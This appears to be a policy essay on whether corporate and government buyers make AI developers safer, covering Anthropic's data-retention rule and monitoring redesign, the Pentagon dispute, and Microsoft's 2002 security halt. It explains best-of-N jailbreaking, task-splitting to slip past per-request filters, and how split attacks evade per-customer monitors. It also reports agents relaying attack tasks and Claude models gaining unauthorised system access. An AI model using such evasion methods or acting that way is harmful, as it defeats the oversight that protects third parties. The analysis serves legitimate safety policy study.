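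A fast release is a bigger problem when the model is hard to assess. Apollo needed new experiments to assess Opus 4.6, and these take longer than repeating old ones. Twelve days might have been enough for a model that was easier to assess, and a slower release might have given Apollo time to design the experiments.

The link to corporate customers is weaker. Accounts of OpenAI's shorter tests attribute them to competition from rivals. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* names Google, Meta and xAI among them, and TechBriefly's summary names DeepSeek. Testing time fell most sharply between 2023 and late 2024, when OpenAI was mainly a consumer business. No report says that the OpenAI employees who wanted more time for GPT-5.2 during the code red meant to use it for safety tests.

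Comparing developers also does not clearly show that corporate demand shortens safety testing. In February 2025 METR had about a week to test a model from Anthropic, which relied on corporate customers, and seven days to test one from OpenAI, which relied mostly on consumers. Later testing periods were often shorter for Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, but different organisations did the testing, so the difference may have little to do with who buys the models.

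Premise 4 is therefore partly right. Faster release has reduced the time for outside testing and led to at least one missing assessment, although the developers' strongest safeguards improved over the same period. Corporate customers probably contribute by making it costly to fall behind a rival, but consumers and investors do too. The published record contains no case in which a developer dropped a safety test to keep a corporate customer.

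## Buyers who pushed against safeguards

Corporate customers have persuaded a developer to relax a safeguard, though no published case shows a developer skipping a safety test for them. In September 2026 Anthropic partly dropped a rule that let it store and analyse what customers sent to its Fable models. Earlier that year it had refused the US military's demand to lift two limits on the use of Claude, and the government barred Claude from defence contracts. Neither dispute concerned a release date, but a buyer who gets a safeguard removed reduces the safety margin even if no model is released sooner.

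### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The rule overrode zero data retention terms and also covered companies that used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If a filter checks each request separately and blocks 99.5 per cent of them, an attacker who makes 400 independent attempts still has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A program with access to the account's history could detect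 the repetition after a dozen attempts.

Attackers can also split a job into harmless-looking parts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an OpenAI manager's example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites a real operation against about 50 organisations, which Anthropic documented in September. In that operation, an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next.

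Only a small group of approved Anthropic staff could read the stored text, and only through a controlled process, for example after automated systems had flagged a conversation. A log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted most text after 30 days but could keep flagged text for up to two years, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy*.

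Anthropic seems to have chosen its data retention rule for Fable itself, because the rule took effect three days before the government made the company withdraw the model. The Financial Times, however, has attributed data retention rules for Fable to the Trump administration.

### Why regulated companies objected

The hypothetical insurer's contract promises zero data retention, and the insurer has told its business clients which outside firms hold their data. If Anthropic starts keeping medical reports for 30 days, the insurer has to add Anthropic to that list, change its contracts and check how Anthropic stores and audits the data. Anthropic acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many real customers made this complaint.

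A bank has to limit who learns about a merger it is working on, and law firms and hospitals have to keep clients' papers and patients' records confidential. Storing such material for thirty days gives hackers and courts more time to obtain it. Review by Anthropic's staff was a particular problem because rules often restrict who may see privileged legal papers, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. These customers wanted their own trained and cleared employees to do the review.

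Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, writes that financial, healthcare and legal firms couldn't adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That is probably too strong, because the regulation doesn't ban 30-day storage. It requires a company to justify keeping personal data and to bind its suppliers by contract. Anthropic also let customers turn on retention for one project and keep zero retention for the rest. The insurer could have used Fable 5 to write software while an older model kept summarising medical reports. But for its most sensitive work, it would have had to renegotiate its promises or do without the new model.

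On 10 June, a day after the launch, Reuters reported that Microsoft was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. TechRadar reported in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* that Microsoft worried employees would share confidential information with the model. The Free Press Journal reported that the block applied to the internal version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, where staff could still use other Claude models with zero data retention.

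At the same time, Microsoft was selling Fable 5 to customers through Foundry, its service for using AI models. This was consistent with avoiding the model itself, since each customer decides what to do with its own data. But Microsoft has its own models and owns part of OpenAI, so it could avoid Fable 5 more easily than most companies could.

### A rival's offer and a change of course

In a mid-August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", Axios reports. The company still called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks".

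OpenAI did not follow, and about a week later, on 19 August, it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated programs look for patterns across a customer's requests, while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps the text on its own computers, encrypted with a key the customer controls. In both versions, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a problem. It can act against an account on that basis, and the customer can choose to share the text when appealing.

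OpenAI pointed out that many organisations found the storage requirements of some recent models hard to accept, an obvious reference to Fable 5. OpenAI was then testing its system with early customers and planned to start rolling it out in September.

Anthropic announced its own replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, 13 days after OpenAI's preview. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including Mastercard, Visa and a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. Consulting that many companies usually takes longer than 13 days, so Anthropic had probably started before it knew about OpenAI's system.

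The announcement also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until EFS was ready. Only about three weeks earlier, Anthropic had described the stored data as essential. Competition is a likely reason for the concession. OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

### Monitoring data in the customer's own cloud

Both new systems separate the place that holds the text from the program that analyses it. If the insurer adopted EFS in full, a request would go through these steps:

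1. A handler sends a medical report, and filters check that request on its own, as they do for every customer.
2. The model answers, and the system puts the request and the answer into storage that the insurer rents from its cloud provider. Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer.
3. The insurer's own key encrypts the text, and the insurer decides which of its staff can open it.
4. An automated monitor analyses recent traffic for patterns such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or signs of a stolen login.
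5. If the monitor finds one, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains neither prompts nor answers, and the insurer's security team can retrieve it.
6. The team looks up the conversations and decides what to do.

The monitor has to read the text to find patterns in it, so the insurer must let it use the key. The insurer has control in the sense that it grants this access and can keep a record of it. When a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud provider operates the monitor, according to Pogorelec.

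| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers stay | Monitoring across requests | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Yes | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Temporary zero retention | Nowhere, once the model has answered | No | Nobody |
| EFS | In the customer's cloud storage | Yes | The customer's staff |
| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or encrypted with OpenAI | Yes | The customer's staff |

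Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. They also need their own staff to investigate alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security chiefs at regulated firms.

Storing each customer's records separately could make some attacks harder to spot. Suppose a thief uses stolen logins from an insurer and a bank to run half of an attack through each account. A central store would hold both halves, but if a monitor analyses each company's records separately, neither half may look suspicious. A developer could compare alerts from many customers, but this would work only if each half triggered an alert.

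### The gap before the replacement

Companies could start using EFS, still in public beta, around 23 November, when *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that they could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. For the 83 days from 1 September, eligible customers could therefore use Fable models with only single-request checks to catch misuse in the text. Anthropic had written in its announcement that such checks were "not sufficient".

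Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the exemption to eligible customers' own internal business applications, although some suppliers can extend it to their business customers on agreed terms. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. A bank's internal users are also much less likely to include a hacker than the general public is. The remaining risks are stolen logins and agents that go beyond their instructions. Anthropic had reason to worry about such agents, since Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents it reported in July.

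In early December, 30-day retention was still the default for every Fable model. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, a company with zero retention needed Anthropic's express authorisation to use one, and the system rejected its requests otherwise. Eligible customers could also still use the temporary exemption. EFS had not reached Microsoft Foundry by 25 November, so eligible companies using Claude there had to choose between 30-day storage and the exemption. Some companies were therefore probably still using Fable without monitoring across requests, three months after the exemption began.

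### A weaker safeguard or a better one

Anthropic waived a working safeguard for customers who objected, before it had a replacement. The replacement may also be weaker once finished. Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer, whereas OpenAI's system reports the type and severity of each problem to OpenAI. Anthropic's reviewers see misuse at many companies and learn to recognise it, but the security team at a customer such as an insurer may see one serious alert a year. The insurer might also be tempted not to report an incident that would embarrass it.

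On the other hand, zero-retention customers had no monitoring across requests before June. If they refused the 30-day rule, they could stay on older Claude models, where Anthropic still checked each request separately. A strict rule does little good if the companies it covers avoid it, whereas EFS could bring them under cross-request monitoring for the first time. Their own staff may also judge some alerts better than Anthropic, because they know whether a request for attack code came from an authorised security test.

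The exemption weakened safeguards, but only temporarily and to a limited extent. EFS probably improves on what regulated customers had before June. It is harder to say whether EFS works as well as the 30-day rule, because neither company's announcement gives detection rates.

The dispute involved privacy, which protects the buyer and its clients, and misuse monitoring, which mostly protects the people an attacker would otherwise have harmed. Monitoring also protects the buyer a little, by revealing stolen logins and agents that disobey instructions.

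Suppose the 30-day rule would cost the hypothetical insurer $60,000 a year in legal work and notices to clients. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a thief uses one of its logins for an attack, which would cost the insurer $400,000 and outsiders $20 million. If monitoring would prevent the attack, it is worth $4,000 a year to the insurer and $200,000 to everyone else. The insurer refuses the rule, even though the total benefit is more than three times the cost. If it could store the data in its own cloud for $3,000 a year, including staff time, it would accept, because that is less than the $4,000 it would gain.

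These figures are invented, but they show how customers' objections can lead to a better design. Pressure from customers gave Anthropic a reason to make monitoring cheaper for them, but no similar reason to maintain monitoring in the meantime, because under zero retention the insurer loses only the $4,000 benefit, while outsiders lose the $200,000.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The US military has used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, now also known as the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for companies, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these contractual limits and couldn't see directly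 how the department used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

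In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept one. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, and warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

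Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the department, arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier of mission-critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. Officers don't want to ask during an operation whether their next request breaks a supplier's terms. The argument is weaker in this case because Anthropic couldn't have stopped the request, though it could have declined to renew the contract or trained later versions of Claude to refuse such work.

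### The designation and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. On 6 March the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

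A supply-chain-risk designation lets the department exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used security statute. A federal appeals court later called Anthropic's refusal the impetus for the decision, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

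The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | For the department, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the department by two votes to one, 25 September |

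In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it. She noted that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Soon after the designation, the department was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and said the two sides were "very close". Lin accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, but ruled that it had no legal power to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

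The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk, Bot Mutiny reports. Both judges in the majority had raised the unpredictability of AI models at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is somewhat unpredictable, so a government in a dispute with another developer could make the same argument.

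Claude therefore remains excluded from military contracts, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) explains, although a court in California ruled against the wider ban on contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

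### Rivals and corporate sales

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's head of policy described the meeting in a statement to the court, and the government didn't dispute her account. If Hegseth was right, a customer who wanted no limits could go to a competitor, and Anthropic's refusal would mainly change which company's model the military used.

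A group of employees from competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Four technology trade associations also filed a joint brief supporting the company. Neither brief committed any developer to refusing the same contract terms.

The designation also affects companies that buy Claude for their own use. It prevents contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk. A manufacturer that earns 5 per cent of its revenue from the Pentagon might use Claude in every department. It could separate its military and civilian work and prove that it uses Claude only for the civilian work, but dropping Claude everywhere may be cheaper. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For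 Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at the firm Blank Rome, advised contractors to consider eliminating Anthropic's products entirely.

Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Nolan reports that it also warned investors in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. But its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $25 million a quarter, and losing another $1 billion a year in other contracts would have reduced third-quarter revenue by only about 1.5 per cent. Any damage to corporate sales was small compared with the growth in demand, although sales might have grown faster without the dispute.

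### When the buyer is a state

A bank that dislikes a safeguard can ask for a change or buy from someone else. The Pentagon could also threaten to compel Anthropic to supply it and tell other companies to stop buying from Anthropic. But the US Constitution protects speech from the government, so Anthropic could sue for retaliation. It would have had no such claim against a bank that cancelled a contract because it disliked Amodei's essays.

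"All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit when the user is a state. Unlike a bank, which has to obey laws that others make, a government writes many of the rules for its own surveillance, and its lawyers interpret them, often in secret. Courts and legislators can still restrain it, but usually only after they learn what it has done.

Governments have a stronger claim than companies to decide which risks the public should bear. A government is supposed to protect its citizens, who can vote it out, while the hypothetical insurer has no duty to consider a stranger whom a hacker might harm. This is a good argument for letting elected officials, rather than a software supplier, set military policy. It works less well for secret surveillance, which voters may never hear about, or for foreigners in a war zone, who have no vote. Governments can also demand more caution, as the same administration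 did when it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5.

Anthropic changed its retention rule for companies within 84 days but kept its two limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. Money partly explains this. Companies supply about four fifths of Anthropic's revenue, while the Pentagon agreement was worth about four days' revenue at the time. But Anthropic kept the limits even after Hegseth threatened its business with every defence contractor. It may matter more that most of the companies that objected accepted the purpose of monitoring but disliked where their data went, which engineers could change. The Pentagon objected to the limits themselves, so Anthropic could satisfy it only by giving them up.

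## What buyers of business software rewarded in the past

Companies have bought software for far longer than they have bought AI models, so the record of what they reward is longer. In the 1990s they mostly paid for new features and for programs that worked with what they already had. They began to demand security after attacks had cost them money, and even then few changed supplier. The best-documented case is Microsoft, which stopped work on Windows for about two months in early 2002 to look for security flaws.

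### Why suppliers released first and repaired later

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. A program is worth more to each user when many others use it, partly because other firms then write applications for it. The first copy may cost millions, but later copies cost almost nothing. Customers who have invested in a program also find it expensive to switch. Such a market tends to have one dominant supplier, so winning customers early is very valuable. Anderson therefore thought it was often rational for a supplier to say "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

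Security can make a new product less attractive. Strict controls on what applications may do create extra work for the outside programmers who write them, and a system with few applications attracts few users. A supplier competing for those programmers has a reason to leave the controls out and let users deal with the consequences.

Customers could change this by paying more for secure products, but they usually can't tell which products are secure. Anderson compared them to the used-car buyers that the economist George Akerlof described in a 1970 paper. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once buyers notice that only lemons are for sale, the price falls to $1,000.

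The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a claims program would be worth $90,000 a year to the hypothetical insurer if it were secure, and $60,000 if it were not, because of losses from attacks. The secure version costs $77,000 a year to supply and the insecure one $50,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart and thinks each equally likely, it will pay at most $75,000. The secure supplier would lose $2,000 a year at that price, so it withdraws or stops spending on security. This happens even though the secure version is worth $13,000 more than it costs to supply, compared with $10,000 more for the insecure one.

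An independent test could solve this problem if buyers could trust it. Anderson noted that the US government had once tested the products it relied on, but that under later schemes the supplier chose and paid the laboratory, and so could look for the one that asked the fewest questions. Windows 2000 received a certificate under one such scheme, the Common Criteria, after an evaluation that took more than two years. Microsoft had issued 40 bulletins about serious security flaws in Windows 2000 during the product's first 320 days on sale.

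If Anderson was right, customers should care most about security just after an attack, when they can see how insecure a product is. Two attacks in 2001 provided a test.

### Code Red and Nimda

The Code Red worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, spread in the summer of 2001 through a flaw in Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's software for running websites. A second worm, Nimda, appeared on 18 September and spread through email attachments, infected web pages and known flaws in IIS, according to *Nimda Worm* (Ahmad, 2001). Microsoft had already published fixes for the IIS flaws, but many companies hadn't installed them. More than 60 per cent of the IIS sites in one regular scan were vulnerable in June, just before Code Red, according to figures reproduced by the Linux news site LWN.

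Within days of Nimda, Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology, recommended that businesses hit by both worms "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS", as quoted in The Register's *Ditch Microsoft IIS now, says Gartner* (2001). One insurance underwriter was already charging clients who used IIS up to 15 per cent more, according to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*. Microsoft called Gartner's advice extreme and said Nimda had not hurt customers who had installed all its fixes.

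Few customers followed the advice at first. About 80,000 internet addresses stopped running IIS after Code Red, but only around 2,000 of them switched to a competitor's software (Bekker 2001, *Netcraft*). Most of the others seem to have gone offline or blocked outside access. More left after Nimda. The research firm Netcraft counted 131,417 sites that replaced IIS in October (Bekker 2001, *Netcraft on IIS*), and Microsoft's share of active websites fell from 28.5 to 26.4 per cent in a month (Netcraft 2001).

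Some of the customers who left Microsoft's IIS web server may never have come back. The trade magazine Baseline reported that IIS had recovered by the end of the year, with 30.75 per cent of the market, but that figure appears to come from Netcraft's count of all websites, including inactive ones. Microsoft's share by that count had risen even in the month when its share of active sites fell.

High switching costs kept most of the others from leaving. John Pescatore, the Gartner analyst behind the advice, later told Baseline that the cost was "way too high" for 90 per cent of organisations, and could reach $200,000 for one complex application. The Nimda worm cost Boscov's, an American department store chain, about $50,000 in staff time. At those prices, moving one such application would have paid off only if a company expected four more such worms. Companies with simple websites could switch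 for far less. Baseline found a Canadian firm that had done so for $1,500 and a few days' work.

Customers kept using Microsoft's products for sensitive work despite concerns about security. In a survey of 35 security experts at large companies, 77 per cent said security was a top concern with Windows, but 89 per cent used it for sensitive applications, according to Reuters' *Do you trust Microsoft?* (2003).

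### The halt in Windows development

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all employees in a memo that security now came before new features. "All those great features won't matter unless customers trust our software", he wrote. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprints the memo in full. Gates called the new priority Trustworthy Computing. According to Cherry's *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (2002), it was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year and the first of the three to come from the top of the company.

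In the last week of January, Microsoft trained 8,500 people to write secure code. From 1 February they stopped all other work on Windows, according to an interview in DevX. They listed the ways an attacker might get into each part of the system, then searched the code for flaws. They found half of the bugs in the first step, called threat modelling.

Published figures for the halt vary:

| | Figures from 2002 | Figures from 2003 |
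|---|---|---|
| Length | Planned for one month, lasted nearly two | 10 weeks |
| Staff | 8,500 engineers | 8,500, or more than 11,000 |
| Cost | More than $100 million for six months of security work, mostly because of the halt | More than $200 million for Windows security in 2002 |

Fisher (2002) gave the 2002 figures for length and cost in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*. Gates gave the figures of 10 weeks, 8,500 engineers and $200 million in *Gates Memo* in 2003. Microsoft (2003) gave the higher staff figure of 11,000 in an article about its new server software. The 10 weeks probably include the January training, and the 11,000 may include engineers from outside the Windows division. For Microsoft, $100 million was only a little more than one day's revenue.

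The halt contributed to a longer delay. Microsoft had planned to release its next server system alongside Windows XP, which went on sale in October 2001. In March 2002 it postponed the release to the end of that year, citing the security work, though *Windows .NET Server Delayed* (Cherry, 2002) suggested that other problems might be to blame. The product went on sale on 24 April 2003 as Windows Server 2003. The ten-week halt can't by itself explain an 18-month delay, although fixing the problems the engineers found must have taken extra time.

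The new system was more secure by Microsoft's own count. *Security Progress at Microsoft* reports nine bulletins about serious flaws in its first 320 days on sale, down from 40 for Windows 2000. IIS, which Microsoft had redesigned and switched off by default, needed only one bulletin in two years. Lipner and Howard called these results encouraging in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005), but warned that the numbers were small.

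Low use probably doesn't explain the drop, because Windows Server 2003 sold more than twice as many licences as its predecessor over the same period after launch. But Microsoft decided which flaws counted as serious, and it was still issuing urgent repairs. eWeek's *Windows Not Trustworthy* reports that Microsoft had to patch a major flaw in the new system within months of its release, and that the patch was faulty.

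### How much was due to customers

Microsoft's managers and engineers partly credited customers for the company's new emphasis on security. Michael Howard, who trained the engineers, recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) that the worms "led some customers to rethink their use" of IIS. Gates attributed the new approach to discussions with customers and to internal reviews. Brian Valentine, who ran the Windows division, said security had not been a primary concern in earlier server versions and that the worms had made Microsoft reconsider (Migliore, *Microsoft Says Security Emphasis is Paradigm Shift*, 2002).

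But some of the work began inside the company. In late 2001 the team building .NET, Microsoft's new programming platform, found worrying flaws in its own product and stopped development to look for more. That pause became a model for the larger one. Gates also wanted companies to build their online business on .NET and feared they wouldn't if they distrusted Microsoft, so he was thinking about future sales as well as customers who might leave.

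Microsoft first lost measurable sales in 2003, after another worm, Blaster, disabled hundreds of thousands of computers in August. Microsoft (2003) reported in its next quarterly results that payments it had received or billed but not yet earned fell by $768 million to $8.2 billion. That was about $450 million more than the company had expected. Microsoft's finance chief blamed optimistic forecasts and salespeople who were too busy helping customers repair their networks to close new deals, according to CRN's *Security Flaws Emerge As Business Shortcoming For Microsoft*. Cherry (2003), in *Ballmer Addresses Security*, adds that some customers hesitated to sign multiyear contracts.

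Microsoft's total revenue still rose by 6 per cent that quarter. But this time customers had an effective way to punish the company, because even those who found it too expensive to switch could delay their next purchase. Pescatore told the Associated Press that wary companies might upgrade every four years instead of every three, and added, "That's what kills software companies." Microsoft announced better ways of managing patches that October and began issuing them on a fixed day each month.

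Customers were probably a major cause of Microsoft's 2002 halt, mainly because the company feared what they would do. They had used the same insecure products for years without much effect on its priorities. The flaws became obvious only after two worms spread, and Microsoft's engineers already knew what they wanted to change.

### Waiting for the first service pack

A simpler defence against hurried releases was to wait. Many companies wouldn't install a new version of Windows until Microsoft had issued its first service pack, a large update that combines repairs for security flaws and other faults. Gartner similarly wanted companies to hold off on IIS, even if Microsoft rewrote it completely, until users had uncovered the "initial wave of security vulnerabilities", according to the text reproduced by OS2World.

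Suppose a fifth of customers buy a new version at once and the rest wait a year for the service pack. Releasing three months early, without moving the service pack date, brings forward only a fifth of the sales. The supplier then has less reason to hurry and more reason to get the repairs right. This effect was weaker for customers with multi-year contracts, who paid whether or not they installed the new version. It also depended on some customers installing the new version first and finding the flaws.

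Companies were slow to adopt Windows Server 2003. A year after it went on sale, 63 per cent of surveyed companies still ran more than half their servers on Windows 2000, according to Redmond Magazine's *Windows Server 2003 Gains Traction* (2004). Waiting kept them on the less secure version, but only 16 per cent of respondents called security the main reason to move, according to the copy of the article in Redmond Channel Partner.

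Companies that upgraded slowly demanded long-term support because they needed suppliers to keep fixing old versions. Microsoft issued security fixes for Windows Server 2003 until July 2015, twelve years after its release. A supplier that supports each version for ten years must maintain five at once if it releases one every two years, and ten if it releases one every year. AI developers avoid most of this work by retiring old models much sooner.

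Long support also made software less secure, because customers wanted old features as well as old versions. Microsoft's developers wanted to remove some outdated features from Windows Server 2003, but customers still depended on them, so Microsoft kept them and switched them off by default.

Online delivery removed most of this brake. When a supplier runs the software on its own computers, it can change the program for every customer on the same day, and no customer can wait for others to find the flaws. But repairs arrive just as quickly, and the supplier tests and installs each one once for everyone. When companies had to patch Windows themselves, they lacked the time or feared that the patches would disrupt working systems. For nine major attacks on Windows, Microsoft had published the patch an average of 305 days earlier, according to Forrester. eWeek reported that testing and installing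 all 72 of Microsoft's patches from 2002 would have cost about $3,300 per server.

### JPMorgan Chase's letter to suppliers

In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, complaining that they were still putting speed first. Opet (2025) blamed "fierce competition among software providers" for rushed releases without adequate security. Over the previous three years, attacks or failures at the bank's suppliers had forced it to cut some of them off from its systems. Opet wanted suppliers to rank security "equal to or above launching new products", much as Gates had promised 23 years earlier.

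Opet thought online delivery had made the problem worse. Software used to run in thousands of separate places with different defences, but now a successful attack on one large online supplier can reach all its customers. Many of these services also connect directly to a company's email and internal data. He warned that AI agents would spread such risks further. He asked for secure default settings and continuous proof that safeguards work, because he thought annual compliance checks were not enough. He also recommended letting customers keep software and data in their own cloud. Anthropic later offered something similar to companies that objected to its 30-day storage rule.

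The letter is good evidence of what a large buyer's security office wanted, but weaker evidence of what buyers reward. Customers choose products for their features, so suppliers compete on features, and other departments at the same bank may have chosen products this way. Opet acknowledged that companies had "little choice" but to rely on a few leading providers. He urged other customers to refuse unsafe connections too, but set no deadline and named no supplier that the bank would drop.

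### Where the comparison with AI fails

Microsoft could stop work for two months partly because its customers could not easily switch to other products. Many AI customers can switch more easily, so a developer that paused might lose more business. Easy switching would also help customers punish an unsafe developer, if they could see the danger. Anderson's supplier could wait until version 3 to "get it right" because by then it had won the market. An AI developer whose lead lasts only a few months may never win the market in that way.

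Software flaws were also easier to repair than flaws in AI models. An engineer could find the faulty lines, correct them and send every customer the same patch. An AI developer can block a known jailbreak, but the model's dangerous ability remains, and another prompt may bring it out. The developer can withdraw an online model within hours, faster than companies ever patched Windows, but that doesn't undo past attacks or recover a stolen copy of the model.

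Much of the harm from insecure software fell on the companies that bought it. Boscov's paid its own staff to clean up after the Nimda worm, and later cited it as one reason for moving many of its servers to Linux, though cost mattered more. Anderson cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that people who would happily spend $100 to protect their own computers would hardly spend $1 to stop them from being used to attack Amazon. This history is therefore a better guide to how customers will respond to leaks and errors in their own work than to how they will respond to misuse that hurts strangers.

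## Requirements by which buyers can raise safety

In 2001, companies that distrusted Microsoft's security could complain, delay their next purchase or switch to another vendor. A company buying an AI model today can also demand audit reports, contract terms and proof of insurance before it signs. The rival claim is that such demands make developers more careful. This claim is strongest for harm to the buyer and weakest for harm to third parties, which buyers seldom ask about.

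### Why buyers might pay for safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the usual economic argument. If customers prefer safer products and can tell which ones are safer, they refuse the unsafe ones or pay less for them. A supplier that expects to deal with the same customers for years also has a reputation to protect.

The three researchers, all at OpenAI at the time, doubted that this would be enough for AI. Customers can't inspect a neural network for safety, just as they can't inspect aviation software. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor strategy if a failure might be irreversible. The developer may also overestimate the safety of its own model, and many of the people a failure would hurt aren't customers.

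Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies don't cut safety to get ahead of competitors, since they also gain from reaching the market early. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces together make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. If that is right, pressure from customers works best when the law supports it.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) are more hopeful. In *AI Governance through Markets*, they argue that uncertainty about risk already keeps many companies from adopting AI, so a developer that reduces this uncertainty can sell more. They describe four ways to reduce it: insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and due diligence by investors. They don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

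They use a standard formula for the risk-adjusted value (RAV) of an investment:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the average return the company expects, σ(X) measures how much the return could vary, and λ is how strongly the company dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose the hypothetical insurer expects to gain $1 million from model A, with a σ of $400,000, and $900,000 from model B, with a σ of $100,000. If λ is 0.5, A is worth $800,000 and B is worth $850,000, so the insurer picks B, the more predictable model. If λ is 0.2, A is worth $920,000 and B is worth $880,000, so it picks A. Tomei and colleagues note that λ tends to be low when enthusiasm for AI is high, which is when caution would matter most.

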